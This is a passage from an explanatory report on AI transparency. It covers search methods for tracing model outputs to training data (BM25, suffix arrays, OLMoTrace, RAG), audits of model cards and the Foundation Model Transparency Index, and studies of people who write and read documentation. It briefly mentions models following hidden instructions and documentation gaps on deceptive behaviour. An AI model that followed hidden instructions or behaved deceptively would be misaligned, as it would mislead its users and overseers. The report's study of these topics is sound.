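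Anyone can check why BM25 ranked one page above another by looking at the words on each page, which is much harder with embeddings. But BM25 ignores word order, so it scores "ibuprofen weakens lisinopril" and "lisinopril weakens ibuprofen" the same. It also misses synonyms. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small test fell by more than 89 per cent, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9 per cent. Some systems run both kinds of search and combine the results.

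### Searching for an exact phrase

Exact-phrase search finds every place where a sequence of words occurs. Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take too long, so the software builds a sorted index in advance. A *suffix* is everything from some position in a text to its end. A *suffix array* lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, ordered by sorting the suffixes alphabetically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how models work internally, uses the example of "banana", with a dollar sign marking the end and positions counted from 0.

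| Suffixes in alphabetical order | Starting position |
|---|---|
| $ | 6 |
| a$ | 5 |
| ana$ | 3 |
| anana$ | 1 |
| banana$ | 0 |
| na$ | 4 |
| nana$ | 2 |

The suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the table shows that "ana" occurs twice, at positions 3 and 1. To find them, a program checks the middle of the table, works out which half contains "ana", and repeats this on that half. Doubling the length of the text adds one step, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

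In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied this method to training data. Their index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for an entry in the suffix array. For a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index filled 10 terabytes of disk. It could count the occurrences of a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

The main drawback of these indexes is the storage they need. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, needed 52 terabytes to index the pre-training data of OLMo 3. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the storage needed by compressing the text and keeping only a sample of the suffix array. Their index takes up 44 per cent as much space as the text, while an ordinary suffix array built on the same raw text takes up about six times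 as much. But the compressed index is slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of about 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

An exact search that finds nothing rules out that exact wording in the indexed text, which an approximate search cannot do. The text may still express the same idea in other words. Takacs and colleagues note that an exact search can miss a passage because it uses a synonym or because other words separate the important ones. Computer code has a similar problem, since a model can copy a program and rename its variables. Gurioli and colleagues therefore used a vector database to find 100 candidates and then ranked them by *fingerprints*, short codes computed from overlapping runs of characters. In a test on 100,000 snippets with some names changed, this did about as well as fingerprints alone on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4 per cent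 better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. Barmina and colleagues mention another tool, SoftMatcha 2, which searches for phrases but allows for changed, added or missing words.

The next table shows the expected results of a search for "ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril". Advil is a brand name for ibuprofen, and Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril.

| Text in the collection | Exact phrase | BM25 | Embeddings |
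|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril" | Finds | Finds | Finds |
| "Lisinopril may work less well if you take ibuprofen" | Misses | Finds | Finds |
| "Advil can make Zestril less effective" | Misses | Probably misses, as only "can" matches | Probably finds |
| A long list of facts about a patient that mentions lisinopril once | Misses | Finds, with a low score | May miss |

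### How OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens

OLMoTrace finds matches with exact-phrase search and ranks them with BM25. The search covers all of a model's training data, including the examples used in post-training. In their paper on the tool, Liu and colleagues divide the process into five steps.

OLMoTrace begins by finding *maximal matching spans*, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and are not part of a longer match. A span cannot continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end partway through a word. OLMoTrace performs one lookup for each starting position, using all the text from there to the end of the answer. This is faster than searching separately for every possible stretch, of which a 450-token answer contains about 100,000. The full text used in a lookup rarely occurs in the training data, but the lookup shows where it would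 belong in the sorted list. The longest match is always the opening it shares with one of the two entries on either side of that position. In the banana table, for example, "anb" would fall between "anana$" and "banana$". It shares "an" with "anana$" and nothing with "banana$", so the longest match is "an".

Many of these spans are everyday phrases such as "it is a good idea to". OLMoTrace therefore filters them by *span unigram probability*, which it calculates by multiplying together each token's share of the training data. A span of four tokens that each make up one in 100 of the training data has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A span of two rarer tokens that each make up one in a million has a probability of 1 in a trillion. OLMoTrace keeps the least probable spans first, so it would keep the second span before the first, even though the second is shorter. The number of spans it keeps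 is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 spans for a 450-token answer. The developers also tried keeping the longest spans, but this led to less relevant documents.

Next, the tool retrieves up to ten documents containing each span, choosing at random if there are more. A standard warning about ibuprofen, for example, might appear on thousands of pages, and the few the reader sees might not include the most reliable one.

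In the fourth step, OLMoTrace tidies the display by joining overlapping spans into one highlight and combining extracts from the same document. This can mislead readers because, as Ai2's *Going beyond open data* points out, a joined highlight may not occur in full in any single document. Barmina and colleagues avoided this in their version of the tool by joining spans only when the combined text also occurs in the training data.

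Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25. The query is the user's question and the model's answer, and the collection is only the retrieved documents, so BM25 measures how rare a word is within that set. The tool then sorts the documents into high, medium and low relevance and gives the most relevant ones the strongest colours.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computing, on 98 conversations that people at Ai2 had with the models. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. Reading from disk takes most of that time. The index is split into 12 parts, and each token in the answer requires about 960 disk reads.

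Barmina and colleagues rebuilt the procedure because they found that Ai2 had not released all of OLMoTrace's code. They tested their version on 360 pieces of text from training documents. It found the exact text every time and returned the source document for 357. The other three pieces each occurred in more than ten documents, so the source was not among the ten it displayed.

Documents that contain a model's exact words are not always useful. The programmer Simon Willison asked OLMo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the answer included two false jobs. Willison (2025) reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that one matching phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a document about somebody else, and that none of the documents he saw were about him. Ai2 had more success with a model that wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. The tool found that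 date in post-training examples, which were a plausible cause of the error, so Ai2 removed such dates from the data for a later model.

### Searching before or after the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation searches before the model writes its answer, whereas OLMoTrace searches afterwards. Suppose the person with the headache asks a chatbot that can search a health service's website. The system looks for relevant chunks by embedding the question, using BM25, or both. It may then *rerank* the best results with a slower model that reads the question and the candidates together. Such models can be much more accurate than embedding models. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions from their small test at once, it answered all 1,000 queries correctly, while the best embedding model had fewer than 60 per cent of the correct descriptions in its top two results. Reading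 a large collection this way would take too long, so systems do it only for a shortlist.

The system then adds the best few chunks to the model's input, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the chunks and cite them. The model writes its answer from this input, and its weights do not change. If the next user asks something else, the system retrieves different chunks.

Because the chunks are part of the input, they can change the answer. If the search returned a page with the false claim that the combination is harmless, the model might repeat the mistake. The model might also answer from *parametric memory* (what it can produce from its weights alone) and cite the page anyway.

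A search that starts after the answer is complete can't affect that answer. Liu and colleagues use this to distinguish OLMoTrace from RAG products such as Perplexity, which retrieve text before writing an answer. They also describe a feature in Google's Gemini app that searches the web for statements similar to those in a finished answer. A page found this way may still have influenced the model if it was in the training data.

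Readers often can't tell which kind of search produced the links under an answer, since the links look the same in both cases. Some systems search several times, with the model writing a draft, looking for more documents and then revising. Documents from the later search can affect the revision but not the draft. To know which documents could have affected a sentence, an investigator would need a log of when each search ran and what text the system gave the model.

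### What people can index

The same methods work on several kinds of text that are useful for transparency, the simplest of which is documentation. An index of system cards would let a buyer look up how often a model follows hidden instructions instead of reading hundreds of pages. The cards need to be split into chunks carefully. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a test result means little without the name of the product Anthropic tested, so each chunk should include that name. Developers can also use RAG to draft model cards from existing records.

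When developers release training data, people can index it too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names two tools that let people search pre-training data before OLMoTrace existed, the ROOTS Search Tool and GAIA Search. An embedding index of the same data could find paraphrases that exact-match search misses.

Developers can also index *conversation logs*, the records of what users asked and how the model replied. If one user reports a dangerous answer about ibuprofen, developers could use an embedding search to find similar conversations and check whether the error is common. The results would show how the model behaves in practice, including on questions that nobody thought to test. Since people tell chatbots about their health and other private matters, developers have good reason to restrict who can run such searches.

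Researchers can index descriptions of a model's internal *features*, which are patterns in its activations that seem to correspond to particular concepts. A search for "drug interactions" would return the features whose descriptions mention that subject or a similar one. The search compares the query only with the descriptions, so it will miss a relevant feature if that feature's description is wrong.

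## Audits of published documentation

A search through model cards or system cards can return only what developers wrote in them. Several research groups have measured how much developers wrote, by reading the documents themselves or analyzing them with software. Most of these groups have studied Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, where every model has a page with room for a card.

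### Model cards on Hugging Face

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 of its 74,970 models (43 per cent) had a model card, but those models received 90.5 per cent of all downloads. The researchers used software to identify the sections of each card by keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
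|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many training sections listed only technical settings. Only about a third described the training data, which is roughly 24 per cent of all cards. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues had hoped model cards would end. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning against using the model for clinical diagnosis. Such disclaimers protect the developer but don't describe the kinds of mistake a clinic should expect.

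Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card makes people more likely to use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models with unchanged cards as a control group. They measured the effect of the cards as the change in downloads for the models with new cards minus the change for the control group, which removes anything that affected all the models, such as a general rise in traffic.

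In the later batch, downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the control group showed no significant change. In the earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent with new cards and 2.4 per cent without, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect, but this is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the control group was exposed to it too. With so few models, chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well. Even the 29 per cent rise would show only that more people downloaded the models, not that they chose more suitable ones.

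Model cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them for 67 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, and their median length was 238 words. Many still lacked basic facts. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Pepe and colleagues analysed 159,000 models and found that training datasets were disclosed for 14 per cent and information about bias was given for 18 per cent.

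*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them. About 75 per cent included some safety-specific information. The study also counted the words related to safety and governance in each card. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in this count. The developer mattered much more, with cards from Meta and Google using many such words and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models using few.

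This is consistent with the earlier finding that the top 100 models had fuller cards, because the two studies compared different groups. Liang and colleagues compared those models with tens of thousands of others, many of them hardly used, whereas Chae and colleagues compared only models that were already popular. Within that group, demand from users does not seem to produce better documentation. Word counts can also overstate the quality of documentation. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections warn that a model may produce harmful content but do not describe any test or the conditions under which the model's safeguards fail.

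### Two closer readings from 2025

Other researchers have examined the content of smaller samples more closely. In April 2025, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards in full for *AI Model Cards*: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, 10 from Nvidia's catalogue and 10 from Google's Model Garden. They chose models that each site listed as popular, trending, most downloaded or most liked.

Of the 90 cards, 85 described the model in some way and 69 covered its intended use, though often by explaining how to run it rather than what it was suitable for. Only 39 described the training data, 38 gave limitations and 36 reported on evaluation. Developers named problems more often than they explained what they had done about them. Risks appeared in 34 cards and possible bias in 22, but only 4 cards described measures to reduce risks and 5 described measures against bias.

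Large developers' cards also had gaps. Google staff helped invent the model card, but the company's seven Gemini cards departed from the original template and contained less information than its three Gemma cards. Nvidia's cards were the most thorough, with details of training data, privacy and safety. Most of the Kaggle cards described the model and its use but little else.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, studied another 100 cards from Hugging Face. They divided the content into 11 categories and recorded whether each card covered a category in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90 per cent of the cards included the model's architecture, its computing requirements and some measure of performance. Over 80 per cent left out interpretability, or how the model arrives at its outputs. About 65 per cent included safety tests, often superficially.

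These figures are hard to reconcile with the other audits. Mehraj and colleagues found evaluation results in 40 per cent of their cards, which is close to the 47 per cent that Liang and colleagues found for the top 100 models but far below 90 per cent. Mamirov and colleagues counted a passing mention as present, which may explain part of the difference. They also describe their sample only as covering a range of model types, sizes and uses, so it's hard to know how typical it was. The percentage of model cards that report test results therefore means little without the sample and the counting rule.

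Inconsistent headings make gaps in model cards harder to count. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their sample, including 97 for information about usage. Mehraj and colleagues found no card that used the original heading "Quantitative Analyses", though 38 contained such results under names like "Performance" and "Benchmarks". Software that recognises sections by keywords can miss material under an unexpected heading, so some of the gaps that Liang and colleagues counted may not have been real.

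Mamirov and colleagues also built a program that scores documentation automatically. For each topic, such as how often a model makes up facts, the program writes search queries and retrieves passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then separately rate whether the passages cover the topic in detail, mention it or leave it out, and the program uses the majority rating. It then weights the results by topic and adds them up to a score out of 100. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

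The low cost would allow frequent audits of many models, but the scores need checking. The program treats a topic as missing if the search fails to find it, even when the developer covered it. The three language models might also misread a passage in the same way, and Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the models' judgements with those of human readers.

The weights reflect a view of what matters. Safety tests and severe risks make up 45 per cent of the score, while interpretability has no weight, although it was the category most often missing from the 100 cards. A model's documentation could therefore get full marks without any information about how the model computes an answer. Coverage of some safety topics was also poor. Across the 50 models, with 4 points available per model on each topic, the models lost 148 of 200 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on made-up facts and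 116 on child safety.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual cards. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues examined one leading model from each of 13 companies, using 100 yes-or-no questions called *indicators*, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

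The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator, and seven did so. The researchers wrote the reports for six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion and sent the results to the companies, which could object or supply more information. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average at this stage.

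Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. They could reveal facts that no outsider would have found, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process. But the companies that declined to take part may also have been more secretive to begin with.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the three editions of the index. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it.

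Companies disclosed least about training data. On the five indicators covering its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and outsiders' access to it, they averaged 15 per cent of the points. Copyright lawsuits give them a reason to say little. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. IBM earned every point on how it built its model, so at least one company was able to disclose this information. However, IBM put the model's total cost at only $10 million, so it may have had less to lose than companies with much larger models. Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

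xAI scores about 80 per cent in the Atlas, which places it among the best-documented developers, but only 14 out of 100 in the index. The index covered Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the card for a later model, Grok 4.1. That card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which the Atlas weights heavily. In the index, these subjects are a small part of a list that also includes energy use, data workers' pay and protection for whistleblowers, so a company can do well on one scale and badly on the other without either group having made a mistake.

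### Why the average score fell

The average score in the index fell from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but the two editions covered different companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became less transparent. The scores published by Wan and colleagues and by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, make it possible to separate the companies scored in both editions from those scored in only one.

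| Companies | Number | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored in both years | 9 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Scored in 2024 only | 5 | 62.6 | – |
| Scored in 2025 only | 4 | – | 21.5 |
| All | 14, then 13 | 57.9 | 40.7 |

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, roughly a third of the overall 17-point drop. The rest came from the change in companies, because the five that left had a fairly high average and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) had a low one. Adept was an exception among those that left, as one of the two lowest scorers of 2024.

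A change in reporting may explain part of the remaining 6 points. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers wrote those for Anthropic and Mistral. Without these two, the average fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, but some of that drop was probably real, because the company had also switched from a model with public weights to one with secret weights.

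The indicators also changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were adapted from older ones. Many became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that now cover only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has published scores for the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change in scores is due to the new indicators.

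Companies moved in different directions, which is not visible in the average score. Some became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16.

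Much of the increase in 2024 from the previous year's average of 37 came from asking companies for information. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports instead, and Bommasani and colleagues found that each company disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report has since fallen from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

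The 2025 scores appear to be the latest available. The study by Wan and colleagues came out in an academic journal in 2026, but it reports the same round of scoring.

### System cards in 2026

Many cards on Hugging Face are too short to be useful, but system cards from the leading developers have become too long for most people to read. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards, along with related pages. Together these total about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. The article's companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. It also lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026, so a buyer keeping up with them would have had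 a new card to read almost every month.

A document's length is a poor guide to how much attention the developer gave each topic. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, has only half a page on training data. It would therefore score poorly on many of the index's indicators for how a company built its model, as Anthropic's earlier disclosures did.

Cards are difficult to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some focus on a model's capabilities and others on safety or the decision to release it. Some report dozens of measurements and others only a handful. Companies also design their own tests, often with good reason, since older tests may not cover new risks. As a result, two companies can publish long tables of results with very few tests in common.

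Two companies' scores on the same test may not be comparable. The companies may have used different versions or subsets of the questions, given the models different tools, or let one reason for longer. For example, if one developer reports 92 per cent on a set of medical questions for a model that could search the web, and another reports 88 per cent for a model that could not, a hospital can learn very little from the 4-point gap about which model has more medical knowledge. Small gaps are even less informative on the many well-known tests where the best models now score close to the maximum. New and harder tests can separate these models again, but older models that were never tested on them have no scores to compare.

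Developers also differ in what they report about outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention them only in general terms, with little about their methods. METR's contribution to the card for Claude Opus 5.5 was more informative, because it gave the length of access, the number of tasks and the questions METR had not examined. Readers need these details to judge how much weight to give an outside test.

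### Software that drafts documentation

If writing a good card takes time, software could do some of the work. One approach uses retrieval-augmented generation to draft each section of a card from the model's research paper, code and web pages. Research projects on this approach include CardBench, MetaGAI and AdaQE-CG, and NVIDIA has built a toolkit for it.

If software of this kind got three in four entries right, about five of the 20 entries in a card would be wrong. Readers couldn't tell which ones, because a language model writes wrong entries as fluently as right ones. Someone who knows the documented model would have to check every entry. Software that left an entry blank when it found no source would be safer than software that guessed.

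Such software can also do little for the models that need it most, since many of them have poor cards because their developers published little about them anywhere. It can gather scattered facts into one document, but it can't supply the results of tests that nobody ran.

Machine-readable records have the same limit. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an existing tool to produce an *AI bill of materials* for each of 97,940 models. This is a structured list of a model's components, such as its licence, its datasets and the model it was built from. The tool filled in every required field in all of the records, since these fields need little more than the model's identity. A program that checked only those fields would have passed every record, even though the fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental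 impact were often empty.

Automation works better when software records facts as they arise. Liang and colleagues found that about 85 per cent of the environmental sections in their sample came from tools that had also trained the model, so these tools could add an emissions figure to the card without anyone looking for it. Developers could record training dates, dataset versions and test scores the same way. Deciding which uses are unsafe, however, takes the kind of reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt.

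Software can also help auditors. Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with human researchers on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8. It was better at finding facts scattered across many web pages than at extracting details from a few long documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so an expert had to check what it found.

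### What an audit score leaves out

Audits measure whether a document covers a topic and in how much detail, but they rarely check whether the information is true. Suppose the developer of the drug-advice model wrote that it was right on 97 per cent of Spanish questions, when the real figure was 70. The card would get the same marks for evaluation as one that gave the real figure. Auditors also don't usually know why a section is empty. The developer may have skipped a test, or run it and kept the result private.

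A company can also score well on an index because it is good at filling in the form. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. The format made IBM's answers easier to compare, and they may well be accurate, but a high score is not evidence of their accuracy.

Outsiders usually need to rerun a test to check its reported result. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and questions needed to repeat the tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company did for safeguard tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the answers can score well even if it can't handle new questions, and a reader of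 the card could not tell.

The audits also don't show whether people understand what they read. Researchers and programs scored these documents by looking for particular items, and the researchers knew what each item meant. The experiment by Liang and colleagues involved ordinary Hugging Face users but recorded only their downloads. None of the audits tested whether someone who had read a card could predict the model's errors.

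## Studies of people who write and read documentation

Researchers have studied the writers and readers of documentation mainly through interviews and small lab sessions. In their review, Winecoff and Bogen identified four ways documentation might improve how organisations manage AI, but they found limited evidence linking documentation directly to better results. Half of the empirical studies they reviewed took place in a lab, and the rest mostly looked at people in their workplaces or at published documents.

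Documentation could tell people who build on a model or dataset what it is suitable for. Practitioners value this, particularly for finding data and checking that company policy allows them to use it. But readers without technical training often struggle even with simplified details, such as what an accuracy figure means. Some public records also list the wrong licence, so a company that relies on one could unknowingly break the real terms.

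Documentation could also help teams discuss risks. In one study, it helped teams think through how to label gender in their data. But many practitioners only skim a document and then arrange a meeting with its authors, which may not be possible for a clinic that buys a model from another company.

Supporters of documentation also claim that it improves development as a whole, because developers have to justify their choices and auditors have records to check. Support for this claim comes mostly from the people who proposed the schemes and from what practitioners expect. The benefits also depend on accurate records, but staff who are short of time sometimes copy text from documents about other systems.

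Documentation might lead people to notice ethical problems and act on them. Experiments have tested whether it helps people notice problems, but whether anyone acts depends on who makes the decisions. Researchers observed one organisation where staff recognised that identity is complicated but people were still sorted into separate racial categories. Business demands largely determined what the organisation recorded.

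### An experiment with datasheets

Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice about unfamiliar data, in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. The 23 participants came from a machine learning meetup group, online forums and personal referrals. They had 3.5 years of experience on average, and eight were students.

Boyd asked them to plan a project for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs, described as a sample of the available training data. Boyd had built several ethical problems into the task. About 89 per cent of the photographs showed people who appeared white, and 71 per cent showed people who appeared to be men, so a model trained on them might work badly for everyone else. The people in the photographs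 might not have agreed to this use, shoppers would lose privacy, and the shops might punish people for crimes they had not committed.

Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the data came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people pictured had not necessarily consented. Participants worked for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems.

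| First mention of an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it, and the one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned an ethical problem. Four people first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. But all 12 people without a datasheet mentioned a problem by the end of the interview, so they seem to have known enough to recognise the issues when asked about them.

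With so few people, chance could explain the gap between seven and four. If the datasheet made no difference and the same 11 people would have spoken up unprompted either way, random assignment would still divide them at least this unevenly about 22 per cent of the time. The datasheet also stated two of the problems outright, which its author could do only after noticing them. But some engineers spotted problems while reading purely technical details, such as how the photographs were selected, so a description may help even without a warning. The timing may also have affected the results, because Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

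Participants who noticed a problem did not have a clear idea of what to do about it. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that both groups struggled to make concrete plans. Boyd is more cautious, reporting that participants made too few decisions during the task for a comparison between the groups. Many wanted to change the mix of faces but disagreed about the goal. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each demographic group, and one wanted it to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features also differ. All four participants who suggested finding a different dataset had a datasheet.

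Boyd also asked what a model trained on these photographs would and would not be useful for. Answering that question comes close to making a prediction, but nobody trained a model to check the answers against.

### What readers make of a model card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied whether people could use a model card more easily if they could try out the model while reading. They first showed mock-ups to 10 experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All 10 doubted that analysts without specialist training would understand a standard card or know what to do with the information.

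The researchers then built a working interactive card and interviewed 20 such analysts for an hour each. The analysts first thought aloud while exploring a standard card for a model that judges whether text is positive or negative in tone. Almost half could not say correctly what the model did, including four who thought it was a general tool for sorting text and could not tell what its outputs would be. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure. The analysts were confused partly because the information was split between two cards, one for a general language model and one for the version adapted to this task.

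Next, the analysts watched a demonstration of the interactive card and explored it themselves. They could type in sentences, see the model's predictions and record whether they agreed. They could also compare the model's scores for different groups, and a warning appeared when a group was small. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

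These reactions help designers, but they don't measure how much the interactive card improved understanding. Everyone saw the standard card first, so they had already spent time on the same model when they reached the interactive one. No control group saw only one card or saw the two in the opposite order. Crisan and colleagues counted how many analysts misread the standard card but reported no matching count for the interactive one. The interactive card also had less jargon and stated the model's task prominently. Those changes alone might have cleared up much of the confusion, and a developer could make them to a standard card.

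The researchers did not test whether the analysts got better at predicting the model's verdict on each sentence.

Other readers liked interactivity less. For Hugging Face's *User Studies*, eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, looked at an interactive card designed by one of Crisan's co-authors, and most found it overwhelming. Several suggested offering it to advanced readers in addition to a basic card. The group ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second in the order they would read a card, and rated it the hardest to write.

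Readers' own reports of how well they understand a model can be wrong. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) asked 23 people who work on software products (17 designers, 3 researchers and 3 product managers) to design a way of using a text-summarising model to stop people on a social media site from sharing articles they had misunderstood. Participants received documentation of the model's uses and limits, along with its summaries of 20 articles.

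Five of the six participants with little experience of designing with AI skipped the step of looking at several examples, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of the six said they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17. The second difference could easily be chance in groups this small, but it is a reason not to treat confidence as evidence of understanding. One of the less experienced designers proposed using the summaries to identify and explain links with disputable content. The model was poorly suited to this because it only picks out three important sentences from an article. More experienced designers planned around the model's limits, for example by using it only on factual articles.

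Liao and colleagues looked at the quality of the designs, which is more informative than asking people whether they feel informed. They did not ask participants what the model would do with a new article. Several participants were excited about a page that let them try the model on their own text, which they often can't do at work.

### People who write the documents

Datasheets are also meant to make their writers reflect. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues saw little sign of this among 14 practitioners at one large technology company. The researchers interviewed the practitioners before and after each one answered the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with.

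The participants considered documentation useful, but they did not connect its questions with responsible AI, even though some concerned consent, pay and demographic groups. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for use than about whether anyone should use it or what could go wrong. They also had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and when they couldn't answer a question, they usually didn't ask for help.

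Heger and colleagues warn against treating this as an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants the whole list of questions in a Word file, without the guidance on when to answer each one, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and answering them as the work proceeds. The results don't contradict Boyd's, since people seeing someone else's data for the first time may spot problems more easily than people describing data they use every day.

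Better software might prompt developers to document more. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card next to the code a developer is writing. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before the developer exports the card. It also links sections of the card to the relevant code, so the developer can check one against the other.

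The researchers randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. Everyone received an unfinished model and a poor model card, and spent about 40 minutes choosing a model, changing it and updating the documentation. Three people with the tool and nobody without it added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity. This is weak evidence, because if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in five chance that all three would be in the same group.

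DocML did not help people find mistakes. Without telling participants, the researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the program, including a wrong setting and a wrong description of the data. People with the tool wrote about more topics but corrected only 9 of a possible 24 errors, while people without it corrected 10 of 24. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little time to learn the tool. They had also just reminded both groups about model cards, which may have hidden some of the effect that the tool's reminders would have in ordinary work. Nobody used the finished cards to choose a model or predict its mistakes.

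Tools also can't give people a reason to write good documentation. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often believe documentation counts for less in promotions than product work. Some avoid writing about ethical risks because they feel unqualified to guess how others might use their work. Others fear that a list of risks will give readers a false sense of security.

### Short cards and labels

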